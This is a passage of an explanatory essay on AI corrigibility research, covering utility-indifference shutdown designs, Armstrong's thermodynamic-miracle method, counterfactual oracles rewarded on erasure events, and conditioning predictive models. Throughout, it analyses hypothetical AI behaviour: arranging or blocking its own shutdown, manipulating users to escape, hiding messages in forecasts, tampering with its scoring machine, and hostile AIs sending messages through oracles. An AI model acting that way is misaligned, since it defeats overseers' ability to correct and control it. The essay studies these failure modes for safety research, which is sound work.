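1. If nobody presses the button, U is just u, so E[U | s=0; a] = E[u | s=0; a].
2. If somebody does, E[U | s=1; a] = E[v | s=1; a] − E[v | s=1; a] + E[u | s=0; a]. The first two terms cancel and leave E[u | s=0; a].
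3. The average of two equal numbers is the same number, however likely a press is. So E[U; a] = E[u | s=0; a].

The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as if it were maximizing u and were certain that nobody would press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent still shuts down, because its first action has already fixed the correction and the agent can now gain only by doing well on v.

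An agent can act as if its shutdown button will not be pressed without believing anything false. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effective disbelief and explains it with a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that believes the coin is fair but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. Changing an agent's utility in this way has the same effect on its choices as conditioning, so skeptical hypotheses can influence those choices too.

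Suppose the agent is considering a plan so alarming that anyone watching would have only a one-in-a-million chance of not pressing the button. There is also a one-in-10,000 chance that the camera feed has failed and nobody is watching. (Both numbers are invented.) Conditional on nobody pressing the button, the probability that the feed has failed is about 99 percent, so the agent evaluates its plan as if nobody can see it.

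The agent also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, since v is no longer part of its calculation. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't spend the little extra time needed to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, however much damage the machines could do after a shutdown.

### The infinite improbability drive

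Some of the agent's plans affect who presses the button and when. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1, pays $1,000,000 and wins one time in ten million. Its true expected value is $0.10 − $1, or −$0.90, so an agent that wants money shouldn't buy it. But this agent can also build a device that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The agent acts as if the button will not be pressed, which would mean the ticket had won, so it values the plan at $999,999.

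| | Ticket wins | Ticket loses |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| Does the device press the button? | No | Yes |
| Money gained | $999,999 | −$1 |
| Average value the agent counts | 999,999 | 999,999 |

The last row shows where the mistake comes from. When the ticket loses, the correction gives the agent what it would have expected if nothing had pressed the button, which is the jackpot. Without the device, whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on whether the ticket wins, and the agent correctly values the ticket at −$0.90.

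Fallenstein, who worked out the lottery version, wrote that the agent acts as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely events happen. Yudkowsky calls this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels. *Corrigibility* gives a milder example with a coin. The agent gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the toss. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its estimate rises to 10, because it assumes the button will not be pressed.

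The drive isn't quite infinite, because the device could break. If the device sometimes fails to press the button after a loss, an unpressed button could be explained by either a win or a broken device, and the broken device can easily be more probable.

| Chance that the device fails after a loss | Probability that the ticket won, if nothing presses the button | Value of the plan to the agent |
|---|---|---|
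| 0 | 100% | $999,999 |
| 1 in a million | about 9% | about $90,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.01% | about $99 |
| 1 in 10 | about 0.0001% | about $0 |

So a skeptical hypothesis restrains the agent only slightly here. The agent will buy the ticket as long as the device works more than about 90 percent of the time.

An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button could get people to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people shut it down in those cases. It also has a reason to interfere with anyone who would shut it down after good luck. They compare this behavior to the "managing the news" that critics see in evidential decision theory, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help.

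Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempted repairs. One is to have the agent treat the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent, whatever it does. If an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth, the agent arranges for the button to be pressed if and only if the asteroid hits, then behaves as if this had cut the chance of a strike to 25 percent.

The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the fixed figure to match the real chance of a press, given what the agent decides to do. With the asteroid, there may be no figure that matches. If the figure starts at 10 percent, the agent plans to press the button after a strike, because that seems to lower the chance of a strike to 10 percent. But a strike is actually 99 percent likely, so the real chance of a press becomes 99 percent. If the figure is raised to 99 percent, the agent would rather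 press the button only if the asteroid misses, because that seems to lower the chance of a strike to 1 percent. The real chance of a press is then 1 percent, and the agent changes its plan again.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal was to intervene on the button instead of conditioning on it. This removes the asteroid's causal influence on the button, so the agent no longer seems to gain by linking the two. But the agent also loses correlations it needs. For instance, programmers are most likely to press the button after finding a fault, but an agent that intervenes on the button would plan for a shutdown in which a fault is no more likely than usual. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might give the actual world a probability at or near zero, though nobody had worked out exactly how it would behave.

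### A random failure of the signal

Armstrong's original version conditions instead on the button's signal failing by chance. After someone presses the button, a random process determines whether the signal gets through, which it nearly always does. The agent compares a press that works with a press that fails by chance. Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement as the random process, partly because the probabilities of its outcomes stay constant. If the agent discovered that the signal could not fail, calculating its correction would require dividing zero by zero.

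Fallenstein put this version into the same form as the other one. Let x be 1 if the signal gets through and 0 if it fails. The agent's utility is u unless somebody presses the button and the signal gets through, in which case it is:

U = v − E[v | s=1, x=1; a] + E[u | s=1, x=0; a]

The terms in v cancel as before, so the agent maximizes u with altered probabilities. These are shown here for a 20 percent chance of the button being pressed and a signal that fails one time in a billion.

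| Case | True probability | Probability the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Somebody presses it and the signal gets through | 0.1999999998 | 0 |
| Somebody presses it and the signal fails | 0.0000000002 | 0.2 |

The correction removes the case in which shutdown works and multiplies the weight of the case in which it fails by a billion, which makes up for the weight removed. The agent therefore plans as if pressing the button will do nothing, but unlike the agent in *Corrigibility*, it acts on the true probability that somebody will press it.

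The lottery trick no longer works. The device still presses the button whenever the ticket loses, but now the agent has to consider the case where the signal then fails and it is still running with a losing ticket. It therefore acts as if its chance of winning were one in ten million, and values the plan at −$0.90.

Fallenstein could see no way to build the drive if the signal's failure is independent of everything else, but wasn't sure whether anyone could prove there was none. For events like the lottery draw, the proof is short. Let W be any event that the signal doesn't affect. The agent acts as if its probability were:

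P(s=0) × P(W|s=0) + P(s=1) × P(W|s=1, x=0)

If x is independent of W and s together, learning that the signal failed makes no difference, so P(W|s=1, x=0) equals P(W|s=1). The sum is then P(W), the true probability.

The drive returns if the agent can influence the signal. The agent could make sure somebody presses the button and arrange for the signal to fail only if its ticket wins. The stretched case would then contain only winning tickets.

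Independence can also fail without any scheming by the agent, often because of skeptical hypotheses. With the numbers used at the start for the wire, a failed signal means a 99 percent chance that somebody swapped the wire and forged the inspection record. If there is a 20 percent chance of a press, the agent will act as if the chance of a swapped wire were about 20 percent, even though it correctly believes the chance is one in a million. It will therefore take precautions against a saboteur.

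### Bets that the agent is sure to lose

Even with perfect independence, the agent has a serious weakness. It acts as if the signal can't get through after the button is pressed, when the signal almost certainly will, and anyone who knows this can make money from the agent.

In Fallenstein's example, the signal has a 10^-100 chance of failing. Suppose the agent has $1 million and finds a businesswoman with $10 million. It offers to have its own button pressed and to bet on the signal. If the signal gets through, the agent pays her everything it has, and if the signal fails, she pays it everything she has. The true expected value of the bet to the agent is:

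−$1,000,000 × (1 − 10^-100) + $10,000,000 × 10^-100 ≈ −$1,000,000

The agent values the bet at +$10,000,000. The businesswoman thinks it is an excellent deal, so she accepts and takes the agent's money. The agent would have risked the same million to win a cent. The agent now also has a reason to get its own button pressed, which the method was supposed to prevent.

Designers might not care about the money if the agent shuts down as soon as it loses. But they could also use the method to replace an AI's goals, and the AI with the corrected goals would then start out bankrupt. Forbidding bets wouldn't be enough, because many ordinary plans work the same way. If skipping a safety check saves a cent and does harm only after a successful shutdown, the agent will skip it. Soares and colleagues accept that Armstrong's version leads to bad gambles, but write that it avoids the problem with the heavy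 machinery. It is hard to see how it does so under Fallenstein's formula, since the agent still ignores v and so gains nothing by making the machines stop.

Making the signal fail more often would help with the skeptical hypotheses but not much with the bets. If the signal failed one time in 1,000, the agent would still value the bet at $10 million, though the bet's true expected value would be about −$989,000.

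### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong later generalized the idea. He wanted an AI that acts as if some event were almost certain, even though its designer knows the event is almost impossible, and that still behaves sensibly when the event doesn't happen. His solution uses what he calls a thermodynamic miracle, in which the random motion of molecules overwrites a signal with noise.

The designer gives the AI the same utility, C, in every world without a miracle. Its expected utility from an action is then:

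P(no miracle) × C + P(miracle) × E[u | miracle; a]

The AI can't affect the chance of a miracle, so the first term is the same for every action. To maximize the sum, it only has to maximize E[u | miracle; a]. The probability of the miracle makes no difference, as long as it is above zero.

Suppose a designer sends a 100-digit binary code down a wire to turn on a second AI. If a miracle replaces the code with random digits, the chance that they match the right code is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, so the first AI plans as if the second will stay off. In reality, the code arrives and the second AI turns on. The first AI now cares only about worlds in which noise replaced the code with an identical copy, an event called a "false miracle". The second AI is running in those worlds, so the first drops its earlier plans and makes new ones that account for it.

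In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong calls a process like this a scrambling point, where two different pasts lead to the same future. An untouched code and an accidental copy have the same effects from then on. The agent that denied Kennedy's assassination had to investigate for years before it reached such a point, but the designer can build one into the wire.

One reader of the proposal doubted that this differs much from giving the AI a false belief. An AI that finds itself in a world it doesn't care about will act on the tiny chance that its senses are wrong. Armstrong's own numbers make this worry serious. Once the AI sees the second AI running, it has two explanations that involve a miracle. Either noise reproduced the code, which has a probability of 2^-100, or noise produced something else and the AI is mistaken about what it sees. If the chance of such a mistake is even one in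 a trillion, it is about 10^18 times as probable as the accidental copy. The AI would then keep acting as if the second AI were off, even though it can see it running.

A shorter code would fix this, but the designer has to know how often the AI's senses fail. If the chance of a mistake is one in a trillion, a code of up to 33 digits keeps the probability of the mistaken-senses explanation below 1 percent. Noise would still reproduce a 33-digit code only once in about 8.6 billion miracles, so the AI would plan much as before. However, an AI that takes deception seriously may put the chance of a mistake far above one in a trillion.

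Another reader pointed out that the AI would sacrifice anything in the ordinary world for a slight gain in the world with the miracle. This follows from the formula, and it is the same weakness that made the agent accept the ruinous bet. A supporter replied that the method is only for finding out what an AI would do under a false belief, and that containing the AI is a separate problem. But the danger remains, because finding out requires running the AI in the ordinary world.

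A third reader asked what would stop the AI from planning around a miracle elsewhere on the wire or at another time. The reply was that the designer must specify the place and time. Armstrong admitted that defining a thermodynamic miracle, and ensuring the AI can't cause one, would be difficult in practice.

Armstrong also sketched a version that needs no rare physical event. A computer predicts how probable the AI considers each possible 100-digit signal, then sends the one it considers least probable. In a tie, the computer sends the first signal on the list, which is 100 zeros. If the AI considered any signal more probable than the rest, the computer would not send it, so the AI has to consider them all equally probable. The designer then knows which signal will be sent, but the AI can't act on that knowledge. Armstrong trusted the physical version more, because a clever AI might get around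 the computational restrictions.

### Later designs

Nobody has yet found a version of indifference that meets all the requirements in *Corrigibility*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes one requirement and allows an AI to cause its own shutdown, since this could be good if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. On that view, a device that presses the button after bad luck is not wrong in itself. But the agent with the lottery ticket would still be wasting its money, because it overestimates its chance of winning.

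Some simple learning systems ignore interruptions without any correction. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied agents whose operators sometimes override their actions. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each situation by assuming that it will take the best available action next, so it never learns to avoid situations where people tend to interrupt it. Arbital attributes this to the agent having no way to represent being interrupted, and says a more general AI probably would not share this limitation.

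Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to use a much more likely event. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns points for those drinks, so it gives wristbands to everybody. But 1 percent of the time, a human checks a customer's age. If the drinks affect the robot's reward only when this happens, with a point for serving an adult and a penalty for serving a minor, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The check must be what Armstrong and O'Rourke call unriggable, meaning that the robot can't change the probability of a check. Because that probability is 1 percent, skeptical explanations account for less than 1 percent of the probability of a check as long as their combined probability is below about one in 10,000.

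The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that compares possible futures only with others of the same length. It then has no reason to give anything up for a longer future by avoiding shutdown. But Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. This stretches the probability in the same way as in the table for Armstrong's signal, and could lead to similar gambles.

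Hudson's own design lets the AI refuse changes to its goals without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent them. The designer rewards each action according to what the AI predicts the action would achieve if the AI refused all changes, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The AI maximizes only this immediate reward, so it accepts changes but otherwise acts as if it were going to refuse them.

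This avoids the improbability drive, because a losing ticket would still lose if the AI ignored the button. It also doesn't depend on a freak accident, since the AI could refuse at any time. But the formula still seems to allow bad bets. Suppose the AI can stake $1 million against $1 that nobody will change its goal. The formula counts this bet as a $1 gain, because the AI would win if it refused every change. The AI then accepts the next change and loses the million. Hudson proves that the design doesn't reduce performance, but only compares performance up to the first request for a change.

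Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which an agent tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. When the human reaches for the switch, the agent takes this as evidence that carrying on would be a mistake and allows the shutdown, so it doesn't have to act on distorted probabilities. As Hudson points out, this works only if the AI is already trying to satisfy the human's preferences, and how to build such an AI is an open problem.

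## How rare can the event be on which a counterfactual oracle is rewarded?

The wristband robot's goal depended only on the 1 percent of cases in which a human checked a customer's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the same idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle could still be dangerous because people act on its answers. A very capable one might find an answer that persuades its users to release it.

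Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's escape, and escaping earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes its reward will therefore give such an answer. The operators could remove this incentive by switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer, but then it would have no incentive to be accurate either.

### Rewarding the answers that nobody reads

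A counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when a rare random event, the erasure event, hides its answer from people. Each question goes like this:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw determines whether people will see it.
3. Usually they will. The system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw triggers an erasure. An automated system stores the answer where nobody can see it, waits until the truth is known, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

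Let F be the quantity that the users ask about, such as a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. The indicator I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here S is a proper scoring rule, which is a rule whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its honest expectation of F. A common one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The best answer is then E(F|E), the expected value of F given an erasure, for these reasons:

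1. The oracle earns nothing without an erasure, so its expected reward is P(E) times its expected score given an erasure.
2. With the squared error, the expected score given an erasure is −[Var(F|E) + (E(F|E) − o)²], where Var(F|E) measures how much F varies.
3. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so o can't affect F. The oracle can change only the last term, and it makes that term zero by answering E(F|E).

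(A designer would want to add a constant to this score. Otherwise even a very good answer would earn slightly less than the zero that the oracle gets when people read it.)

The probability of erasure multiplies every expected reward by the same number, so it has no direct effect on which answer is best. It can have an indirect effect, because E(F|E) describes the world in which an erasure has happened, and that world can change as erasures become rarer. A designer may therefore be unable to make erasure as rare as he likes without changing the best answer.

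### Twenty-six fictional companies

The design is useful because predictions can influence what they predict. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction would come true. Rewarding accuracy therefore doesn't determine which one the oracle makes.

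Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a simpler case, in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a prediction, the first company makes 25, the second makes 24, and so on down to zero. If people do see it, each company makes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For example, company 20 would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction. If the oracle predicts 6 and people see it, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8.

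The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the published ones, because it was still predicting what each company would make if nobody had seen a prediction. In published episodes, a perfectly trained network would predict 1.8 too low for company 20, and its mean squared error over all 26 companies would be about 19.

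An oracle rewarded on published predictions would instead predict 10.5 for company 20, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5. This is a fixed point, a prediction that comes true once people have read it. Armstrong later suggested comparing the two kinds of prediction to measure an oracle's influence. Users could tell from the gap between 6 and 10.5 that the prediction itself affects the result.

The experiment confirms that the reward trains a network to predict the erasure world. It isn't evidence that the design is safe, because a network this small couldn't have manipulated anyone. It also doesn't show how many more questions training takes when erasure is rare, because Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the error against the number of erased episodes rather than the total number of questions.

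### The trade-off

If erasure is rarer, people can read more of the oracle's answers, but the oracle gets less feedback and the erasure world becomes stranger. Suppose the designer rewards the oracle whenever nobody reads its answer. This could happen for unplanned reasons, such as a power cut, a war, or the whole exchange being a test whose results nobody wants. The table assumes that it happens for such reasons one time in 100,000, which is an invented figure.

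| Rate of planned erasure | Answers that the draw leaves visible | Planned erasures per million questions | Share of unread answers that planned erasure explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 1 | 9% |

The event's probability can safely be as low as about one in 1,000 if the designer accepts that unplanned causes, such as wars and power cuts, make up 1 percent of the cases in which the oracle is rewarded. At that probability, the oracle can almost ignore those causes. At one in a million, they account for 91 percent of the rewarded cases. If all of them would wipe out company 20's profit, the oracle's best answer falls from 5.94 at one in 1,000 to about 0.55 at one in a million. Its users would then mistake a description of a disaster for a prediction about an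 ordinary year.

The designer gains very little by making erasures rarer. Lowering their probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million saves at most one answer in 1,000 from erasure, but the oracle then has to answer 1,000 times as many questions to get the same amount of training. If it needed 1,000 erasures to learn a task, it would have to answer about a billion questions instead of a million.

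But each erasure can be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if users ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure so that the automated system can compare the result with the oracle's answer. Many of the most useful questions would also require expensive work after an erasure. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, and warned that a counterfactual oracle's answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best suggestions for this design were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the prize with ideas of this kind, such as having the oracle predict the best future posts on a research forum. If the work would cost $1 million, an erasure rate of one in 100 adds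 an average of $10,000 to the cost of each question, and a rate of one in 1,000 adds $1,000.

Paul Christiano has proposed a similar scheme in which an AI predicts what a human overseer would tell it, and consults the overseer on perhaps 0.001 percent of its decisions, so that one person could oversee thousands of machines. Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that a sophisticated learner could make good use of unlabeled data, so a shortage of labels need not be a serious obstacle. That is a reasonable reply about training, but it doesn't make the rare event any less strange. At a rate of 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, planned erasure explains only half of the unread answers in the table.

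### Tying the reward to the random draw

The designer can avoid most of this problem by tying the reward to the random draw itself, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula does. An answer that goes unread because of a war then earns nothing. If the draw is independent of everything else, conditioning on it doesn't change the probability of a war, however rare erasure is.

The oracle may still suspect that somebody has rigged the draw to hide every answer. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten million. At an erasure rate of one in 1,000, rigging accounts for only about 0.01 percent of erasures. At one in a million, it accounts for 9 percent, and at one in a billion, 99 percent. So there is still a limit on how rare erasure can be, but it can be much rarer than before.

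The machine that scores the oracle also has to survive. One contest entrant proposed having the oracle predict future newspaper articles, partly to get early warning of disasters, but noted that it couldn't predict any disaster severe enough to disable it or its scoring system. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an earthquake that would destroy the scoring machine. The oracle gets no reward if the earthquake happens, so if asked whether it will, the oracle's best answer is a confident no. In effect, the oracle conditions on both an erasure and the machine's survival.

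The oracle's users might also lose control of the reward signal. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, considers a hostile AI or an unfriendly government that takes it over. He also considers an oracle that comes to believe, perhaps correctly, that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will replace the signal at some point. In both cases the oracle might give answers that benefit the new controllers at its users' expense. Wei Dai therefore objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their design as safe.

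The rarer erasure is, the more sensitive an oracle is to such possibilities. Suppose an accurate answer gets a reward of 1 after an erasure. A manipulative answer gets nothing then, but if people read it, there is a probability p that somebody will find a way to give the oracle a reward of 1 anyway. If q is the erasure rate, the expected reward is q for accuracy and (1 − q) × p for manipulation. Manipulation therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is greater than q / (1 − q), which is almost the same as q when erasure is rare. That threshold is about one in 1,000 if erasure happens one time in 1,000, and about one in a million if it happens one time in a million. It would be even lower for an oracle that could hide its message in the last few digits of an accurate forecast, because the oracle would give up hardly any accuracy.

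### One past and two futures

To meet Armstrong's condition, the designer has to choose a random process for which supposing the event changes the future but not the past. For an oracle, Armstrong wants the reverse of a scrambling point, so that one past leads to two futures, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't.

He suggests creating this split with a noisy wire, a quantum event or a chaotic process. The process doesn't have to be truly random, but the oracle must be unable to predict its outcome. Suppose the draw depends on the exact temperature outside, and the oracle understands weather much better than its designers do. It might work out that an erasure would require a cold week, and raise its forecast of heating bills. The forecast would then be too high for the ordinary week in which people read it.

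Christiano's scheme relies on the same condition. The system decides which cases to use for training only after the AI has acted. If the AI can't predict that decision, it can't tell training from real use, so an AI that behaves well in one must behave well in the other. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but he thinks it is useful to know that a nearly perfect solution exists for extreme cases.

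### People who think their models are wrong

The oracle may be certain that a fair draw hid its answer, but if erasure has a probability of one in a million, its users may find it easier to believe that something is broken. Armstrong worried that after an event this rare, people might decide that all their models were wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might feel embarrassed and try again. The oracle has to predict these reactions, so they affect its answer even if its own beliefs about the draw are sensible.

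To prevent this, Armstrong proposed a switch with two stages. He described it for a signal that turns on an AI, but it would also work for an oracle's answers. The signal first goes through a stage that blocks it 1 percent of the time, and then through a stage that blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The AI's counterfactual is a failure at the stage with probability ε. People see only that the signal didn't arrive, and the probability that the 1 percent stage was responsible is:

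P(1 percent stage failed | signal blocked) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.99 percent. People therefore treat the extremely rare failure as an ordinary one. Since they expect the signal to fail one time in 100, they also have reason to prepare for failure, perhaps by buying insurance or promising not to try again immediately. Armstrong adds that the method is unsuitable if the failure would be extremely dangerous.

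The switch only has to mislead people, and it doesn't reduce the AI's own doubts. If the AI thinks sabotage of the rare stage is more likely than ε, it will still plan for a saboteur. With an oracle, a designer who is willing to lose 1 percent of the answers at the first stage could more simply reward the oracle for those answers and leave out the second stage. People would react just as calmly, and the designer would get 10,000 times as much training data as with ε at one in a million.

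### Asking again and asking several oracles

Users who try again after an erasure can defeat the design even if they stay calm. Suppose they always ask a second oracle the question about company 20. If nobody would ask a third, the second oracle answers 6, and people read this, so the company makes 7.8. The first oracle therefore answers 7.8, and when people read that answer, the company makes 8.88. If users were willing to ask another oracle after every erasure, the first oracle's answer would approach 10.5, the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid.

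Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that nobody repeat the question after an erasure. The users really want E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if erasures hide both answers. One reader suggested having the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that this is a far less probable event. With an erasure rate of one in 1,000, the probability of two independent erasures is one in a million, and of three, one in a billion. He added that ignoring every answer would probably leave the users very frustrated, and their frustration would then shape every answer. He thought it better to discourage people from asking again. A sample entry in *Contest* has the programmers wait a month before putting the question to any oracle.

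Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would keep such a promise. People want answers to all their questions, and could ask the same thing in different words. Answers to logically connected questions might also reveal the hidden answer.

Separate organizations can cause the same problem without breaking any promise. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own prediction, but expects people to see the other's. If both predicted company 20's profit, the only prediction they could agree on would be 10.5. A reader of Wei Dai's post raised a similar worry about oracles that learn from each other's published predictions, and suggested that their owners could avoid it by using the same random number generator. All the predictions would then be hidden together with a probability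 of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, but competitors would have to cooperate.

Rubi and Johannes think that fixed points would disappear entirely only if the oracle described a world in which oracles can't exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do that, since no random draw can make oracles impossible. Its answers might also be less useful, because people in such a world could still produce good research on AI safety but wouldn't need policies for delaying dangerous AI. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle with a simple one that makes a fixed prediction, and having the real oracle predict what would happen then. If the simple oracle predicted 6 for company 20, the real one would answer 7.8. A world with a simple oracle is closer to ours than one in which the oracle says nothing, although somebody still has to choose the simple prediction.

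### Dangerous erasure worlds

An oracle can also give harmful answers by accurately predicting a harmful world. One entrant in *Contest* proposed that if the oracle stayed silent, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The entrant pointed out that a hostile AI might take over during the week and write the message itself. The oracle would then pass its message on to people in a world where the hostile AI didn't yet exist.

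Making erasure rarer doesn't help, because every answer that people read describes what would happen after an erasure. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile AI would take over during the week after an erasure, and that the oracle picks one message at random according to its predicted probabilities. About one answer in 100 would come from the hostile AI, whether the erasure rate is one in ten or one in a trillion.

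If people use many oracles whose prediction periods overlap, a message could pass back through them from decades in the future. The entrant concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai replied that this was too sweeping, because a hostile AI would have to be willing to sacrifice something in its own world to gain control of another world where no erasure had happened. Whether the benefits of such oracles outweigh the risk would depend on the probabilities.

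Another proposal in the thread was to use oracles less after an erasure and compensate clients with "erasure insurance". The entrant agreed that messages couldn't travel through a chain of oracles if people stopped using all oracles for N days whenever one that predicts N days ahead had an erasure. But a hostile AI that arose within those N days could still write a message. Armstrong suggested limiting oracles to predictions a few minutes ahead, which would give a hostile AI very little time to take over. He first thought that a chain of oracles could only bring forward a hostile AI that was coming anyway. He later doubted this, because two oracles with independent erasures might cooperate to create a hostile AI that would reward them both.

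These pauses are a reason to make erasure rarer. Suppose an organization asks ten questions a day and stops using oracles for 30 days after each erasure. At an erasure rate of one in 100, an erasure happens after about ten days of use, so the organization spends three quarters of its time waiting. At one in 1,000, it spends less than a quarter. At one in a million, it would pause about once every 270 years, but the oracle would have almost nothing to learn from. An organization that asks many questions may therefore do best with a rate near one in 1,000, while one that asks a few cheap questions could choose one in 100.

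### What the oracle learns from its training

These calculations all assume that the oracle maximizes the reward the designer wrote down. Rubi and Johannes argue that training doesn't guarantee this, because oracles with different aims can give the same answers during training. For example, an oracle that cares about its scores on later questions might give a slightly worse answer today if this would lead people to ask easier questions tomorrow. It could do so even if it scored perfectly on every erased episode in its training data, as long as none of those episodes gave it a chance to make later questions easier.

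Wei Dai argued in the discussion of his post that online gradient descent, a common training method, should remove such long-term aims. It adjusts the network to reduce its error on the current question, so it should work against any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for an advantage later. Another researcher replied that an AI with long-term aims might be simpler or easier for training to find. Other training methods could also favor such aims. Suppose a method leaves the network alone after each success and completely randomizes it after each failure. The network that lasts longest will be one that does well on all future questions, which could include making those questions easier. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle trained with their method would more likely than not care only about the current question, but say that nobody can yet guarantee this or test for it.

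Even an oracle that cares only about the current question might try to influence its reward. Wei Dai and his readers compared an oracle that tries to match the true answer with one that tries to get a good score from the scoring machine. The two behave identically until they have a chance to tamper with the machine. More erasures won't distinguish them if none offers such a chance, so researchers would have to examine the network's internals.

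If erasure is rare, the oracle also might not learn the task at all. One contest entrant wanted people to answer a question after an erasure by asking the oracle several smaller questions. The designer could reward the oracle only if erasures hid all the smaller answers too, so that it never gained by manipulating people. With an erasure rate of one in 1,000 and two smaller questions, all three answers would be hidden one time in a billion. The entrant suggested making erasure more likely with each further question. Wei Dai objected that people would then have to work out every hidden answer by hand, which could take more effort than they had available.

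A designer who can't wait for enough erasures could start by training the oracle on historical data, which contain none of its predictions. But Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle trained only on the past might learn to predict either what will really happen or what would happen if nobody read its answer, since the two never differed in its training. They also mention using a generative model, which learns to continue text or other data. The designer would have it continue from a description of a world in which nobody has seen the oracle's prediction. This would need no erasures, but it would work only if the model interpreted the description as intended.

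## What does a predictive model infer from an improbable prompt or observation?

How a generative model continues a text depends on where it infers the text came from. If a designer gives it the first page of a research paper dated 2035, it may infer that the page came from a real paper, from science fiction, or from a user testing how it would respond. It will write the paper the designer wants only if it infers that the page is real.

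### Conditioning on a document

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose getting useful work out of language models by conditioning them. They treat a language model as a predictor that observes the world through a camera. The camera is the whole process by which people write text, put it on the internet, and collect and filter it into training data. A user's prompt conditions the model on that text having come through the camera, and the model predicts what came next. Nobody is sure that language models work like this. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb, but they consider the predictor view plausible.

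Their main example is AI safety research. A user would condition the model on the existence of a paper that solves some hard problem, then read what the model predicts human researchers would have written.

A user can condition a predictive model only on observations. She can tell the model that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there, so the model has to infer what produced the picture. Better models can reach stranger conclusions. Suppose the observation is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might guess that he went home to his family. A model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake, because that is one of the few causes the model could not have foreseen.

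Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they gave it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what a real article with that title would have contained. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote a report with a purported solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce.

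### Genuine paper, fiction, test or AI author

The odds calculation is the same as for the wire. The ordinary hypothesis is that human researchers wrote the paper. The rivals are that it is fiction, that somebody wrote it to test the model, or that an AI wrote it. Suppose that, before seeing the page, the model gives a probability of five in a million to meeting a fictional page like this one, four in a million to meeting a test, and one in a million to meeting an AI's work. (These figures are invented, and each is a prior multiplied by a likelihood.)

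| Probability of meeting a genuine paper like this | Genuine | Fiction | Test | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
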